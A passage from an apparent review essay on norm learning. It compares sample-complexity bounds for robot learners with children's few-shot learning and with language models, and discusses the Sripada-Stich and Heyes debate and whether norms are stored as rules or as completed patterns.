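The next table uses e = 0.1 and d = 0.05. With the number of examples listed there, the learner can be 95% sure that its rule is right in at least 90% of situations.

| Candidates | H | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| One norm out of the orchard's 68 | 68 | about 72 |
| A million rules | 1,000,000 | about 168 |
| Any five of the 68 norms | 10.4 million | about 192 |
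| Any subset of the 68 norms | 3 × 10²⁰ | about 501 |

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a list a million times as long requires only 138 more examples. This helps designers who worry about leaving out the right rule. But the size of the list depends on what the learner has to work out. Oldenburg and Tan's learner didn't know how many norms were in force, so its problem belongs in the last row of the table rather than the first.

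A robot among people would rarely meet the conditions of the bound. One moment in a library is much like the next, so the robot's observations aren't independent, and people make mistakes when they object. If labels can be wrong, or the right rule may not be among the candidates, the learner can't discard a rule after one mismatch and has to estimate how often each rule fails. Estimating this to within 0.1 for all 68 candidates, again with 95% confidence, takes about 395 examples by the standard formula, (ln 2H + ln(1/d)) / 2e². The bound also doesn't account for how serious an error is, so a rule that is right 90% of the time may still be wrong every time there is a fire alarm.

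The bound gives a number of examples that is always enough under its assumptions, but a learner may need far fewer. For example, with a single candidate, the formula still gives 30 examples, although a learner whose only candidate is right needs none.

A learner can do better with a good prior. If it prefers rules with a higher prior, a version of the bound replaces ln H with ln(1/P), where P is the prior probability of the right rule. With a prior of one half, 37 examples are enough, however long the list of rules is. With a prior of one in a million, the learner would need 168, so a prior that fits one community may increase the number of examples needed in another.

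A helpful teacher reduces the number of examples needed even further. Suppose a library forbids talking within a certain distance of the tables, and there are 100 possible distances. For random examples, the bound is 76. A robot that chooses its own questions needs seven, because it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time. A librarian who knows the rule can teach it with two examples, the closest spot where talking is allowed and the spot one step closer, where it isn't.

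The three-year-old also learns more from a single action than she would from a yes-or-no label, because she expects one right way and can rule out all the others at once.

### How much the child has already learned

A three-year-old who learns a norm from one action in the experiment has already been awake for about 13,000 hours (at 12 hours a day), mostly in the company of people who follow norms.

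Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured 11-month-olds' pupils, which widen with surprise. The infants were surprised when a group rejected someone who behaved like everyone else or accepted someone who behaved differently. They already expected conformity to bring approval, about two years before children object to a puppet's use of a suction cup.

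Other parts of the skill develop later. In *Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood*, Zhao, Baron and Hamlin (2016) found that between the ages of two and five, children become more sensitive to whether several people do the same thing. Experience or brain growth may explain the change, and comparing ages can't separate the two. Adults have the skill too. In *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* (2026), participants thought a norm more likely than not after seeing one group member act in line with it, provided that nobody deviated.

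Children are few-shot learners in the technical sense, since they learn a new norm from very few new examples. But this does not show that a learner starting from nothing could acquire norms from a handful of observations.

The same distinction applies to language models. A child who hears 1,500 words an hour has heard about 20 million by the age of three. A large model trains on trillions of words, at least 50,000 times as many, which leaves it much less to learn later. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) recall a 2016 safety problem in which a cleaning robot has to throw away candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones. Researchers at the time expected such common sense to be hard to specify. A language model can already identify which of the two probably has an owner, whereas Tan and colleagues'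 robot had to learn about ownership from corrections.

Comparing children and models by the number of words they receive may overstate how efficiently children learn. Children also see, touch and act, and people respond to what they do, whereas a model learns mostly from written accounts of other people's mistakes. Children may also inherit useful expectations, and nobody knows how many examples those are equivalent to.

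The fair comparison depends on its purpose. A care home that needs a robot to fit in by next week should count only new examples, since the pretraining is already done. A scientist who asks whether norms can be learned from little data has to count all earlier training and experience too, and by that measure both the child and the language model have learned from a lot of data.

Researchers could compare how well children and artificial systems learn by testing each on an arbitrary norm before and after the same evidence and measuring the improvement. Familiar norms wouldn't work, because a model that already predicts average ratings without examples, as in the study by Strimling and colleagues, has little room to improve. With an arbitrary norm, a pretrained model is a fairly good match for a child, because both know a lot about people but nothing about the rule. Oldenburg and Tan's learner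 is a worse match, because it starts out knowing that the answer is one of 68 possibilities.

### Whether norms need a faculty of their own

Researchers disagree about how much of the child's head start is inherited. In 2006, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people are born with mental machinery that evolved only for norms, and that they learn the particular norms from their community. In their model, an acquisition mechanism detects behavior that suggests a norm and infers the rule. An execution mechanism stores the rules and motivates people to follow them and to punish violators. They pointed out that all human cultures seem to have norms, that norms matter for survival, that children follow them early without being taught, and that people comply even when they gain nothing by it.

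Heyes (2023) argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that these facts don't establish inherited mechanisms. Societies with similar problems may have arrived at norms independently. Reading is also important in many societies, but it is too recent for evolution to have produced a mechanism for it. Early development points to inheritance only if children haven't had enough information to learn the skill, and Heyes thinks they have had plenty. Adults reveal their attitudes in casual remarks and emotional reactions without meaning to teach, and children use words like "must" and "should" more often when their parents do.

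Heyes proposes that children begin with general learning processes that they share with many animals. Conversation and instruction then gradually build a special way of reasoning about what is allowed, which Heyes calls a cognitive gadget and compares to literacy. One argument for this is that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one experiment, children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music, and they disapproved of a member who preferred another kind. A mechanism built for injunctive norms (what is right) should not be so easily swayed by descriptive norms (what is common). General learning also fits some experiments well. In *Learning how to behave*, Hertz (2021) used ordinary learning models to analyze how adults adapted to the norms of computer-controlled players, and found that the adults learned faster from what the players did than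 from what the players left undone.

Heyes explains children's protest without norms. In her account, the adult's action feels familiar because the child saw it a minute ago, and the puppet's different action is an unpleasant surprise. The child has also learned that saying "No!" and "must" makes people stop. Researchers could test this account by first making the puppet's action just as familiar, which should reduce protest. They could also reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. Those children should later object to a puppet that copies the adult.

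This explanation does not easily account for the daxing experiment, in which children objected to the same act of building far more when Max had said he was joining the game. Heyes could answer that his announcement led them to expect the game's moves, so his building surprised them. But a child who forms expectations from what someone has committed to doing is already close to understanding a norm.

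Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023), in *Don't Neglect the Middle Ground, Inspector Gadget!*, accept much of the criticism of the idea that humans inherit mental machinery for norms, but think that Heyes gives children too little credit. They suggest that norms develop from ordinary human abilities to share goals and intentions, which already involve a sense of doing something correctly. They cite experiments in which children's objections depended on ownership, on an agreement, or on whether the violator had a free choice. Many of these controlled for familiarity.

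Heyes (2022), replying to commentaries in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, objects that such experiments rarely test one theory against another. They test whether children do what the favored theory predicts, when a rival theory might predict the same. The 2025 study of children in an unfamiliar setting has this weakness. It describes its results as consistent with evolved norm psychology, but a good general learner might behave the same way. Heyes also concedes to the philosopher Kim Sterelny that people may reason about norms exactly as they reason about other things, in which case even the gadget would not be a special way of thinking. *I Know I Should*, an outline of a 2025 symposium by Leibo, Levine and colleagues, describes the question as still unclear.

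Machines could show that general learning is enough. Heyes cites Ayub and Wagner's robot, Pepper, in support of the view that early compliance depends on general categorization and reinforcement learning. Pepper categorized rooms with general methods, but it received no rewards, and its designers told it that there were norms and which questions to ask. The Bayesian learner has a similar limitation. Bayes' rule works for any subject, but Oldenburg and Tan supplied the ideas of prohibition and obligation, which are what the two sides disagree about.

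Language models are better evidence for Heyes. They have no built-in norm machinery, yet training on human text gives them detailed knowledge of what people approve of. This shows how much information about norms a culture makes available, though a three-year-old has encountered far less of it. *Reading the Room* concludes that norm learning needs a built-in assumption about how to represent norms, which seems to support the opposite view. But plain imitation did best on average in its tests, so the newcomers' main problem was not an inability to infer rules.

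### Rules or completed patterns

Sripada and Stich's model stores norms as a list of rules, as do most of the systems in the tables. Leibo and colleagues doubt that people usually work this way. They theorize that a person acts by predictive pattern completion, continuing a situation much as a language model continues a text. In effect, the person asks what someone like them does in a case like this.

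People can state explicit norms as rules, but not implicit ones. For example, they can't say exactly how close to stand to a stranger in conversation, but they notice when somebody gets it wrong. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* compares explicit norms to instructions in a language model's prompt, which the model can follow at once, and implicit norms to what training has stored in its weights. The theory holds that implicit norms guide most social behavior, which would explain why people often enforce norms they struggle to justify.

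The theory allows for rules and conflicts mainly with the view that people choose whatever maximizes a reward. Leibo and colleagues object that researchers who hold this view have to make up the rewards, and that small changes in those rewards can alter the results. For example, the number of detours Oldenburg and Tan's learner needed to see depended on the penalty its designers had chosen.

Heyes argues more directly against mental rules. An observer can describe any regular behavior with a rule, but that doesn't mean anybody has the rule in their head. Victorian children, for example, stood up whenever an adult came in. They may have learned this from smiles and frowns, and repeated it until it became a reflex.

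Rules have an advantage over habits when a norm changes. The language models that were given reversed customs for Seollal followed them at once, whereas a habit would have taken time to unlearn. Leibo and colleagues can explain this as a case of following an explicit norm, so the disagreement is partly about how much behavior comes from explicit norms and how much from habit. The Bayesian accounts of children also don't necessarily imply that the brain stores rules. Partington and colleagues treat hypotheses as structured symbols, but they describe what a learner computes, not how the brain does it. A network that completes patterns could, in principle, perform the same calculation.

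The two-branch network makes judgments that depend on context without storing any rule. This approach suits norms like conversational distance, which a designer would find hard to write down. However, nobody has tested the network in an unfamiliar room.

NormGym provides a hint that stating a norm in words may help a learner apply it in new places. The language models took a written belief into the tests and mostly kept their scores in new places. The reinforcement learners had no written belief, and on norms about where an agent may go, they passed 33% and 44% of the tests in the café but only 8% in new places. The two kinds of learner differ in many other ways that could also explain this result.

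Even with the true norm in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol did not always follow it. It passed every test about where it could go, but only 85% of those about how to move or who gets a seat. A conventional planning program with the same norms passed all the tests.

Neither result refutes pattern completion, because a language model that writes down a rule and obeys it is also completing a pattern. That flexibility makes the theory hard to test. Leibo and colleagues admit that theories based on reward can explain many of the same facts, and argue that theirs is simpler. But their theory makes the large assumption that every person has something like a trained language model in the brain. They deliberately leave open how a person comes to have one, so the theory doesn't yet explain how a three-year-old learns a norm from one action.

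An experiment could come closer to separating rules from patterns by making appearance and meaning conflict. Suppose players in a made-up game must put on a hat before they touch the "well", which is a blue bowl. The game then moves to another room, where a red box is the well and an identical blue bowl holds fruit. A learner that has the rule should object when a player without a hat touches the box, while one that relies on appearance should object when the player touches the bowl.
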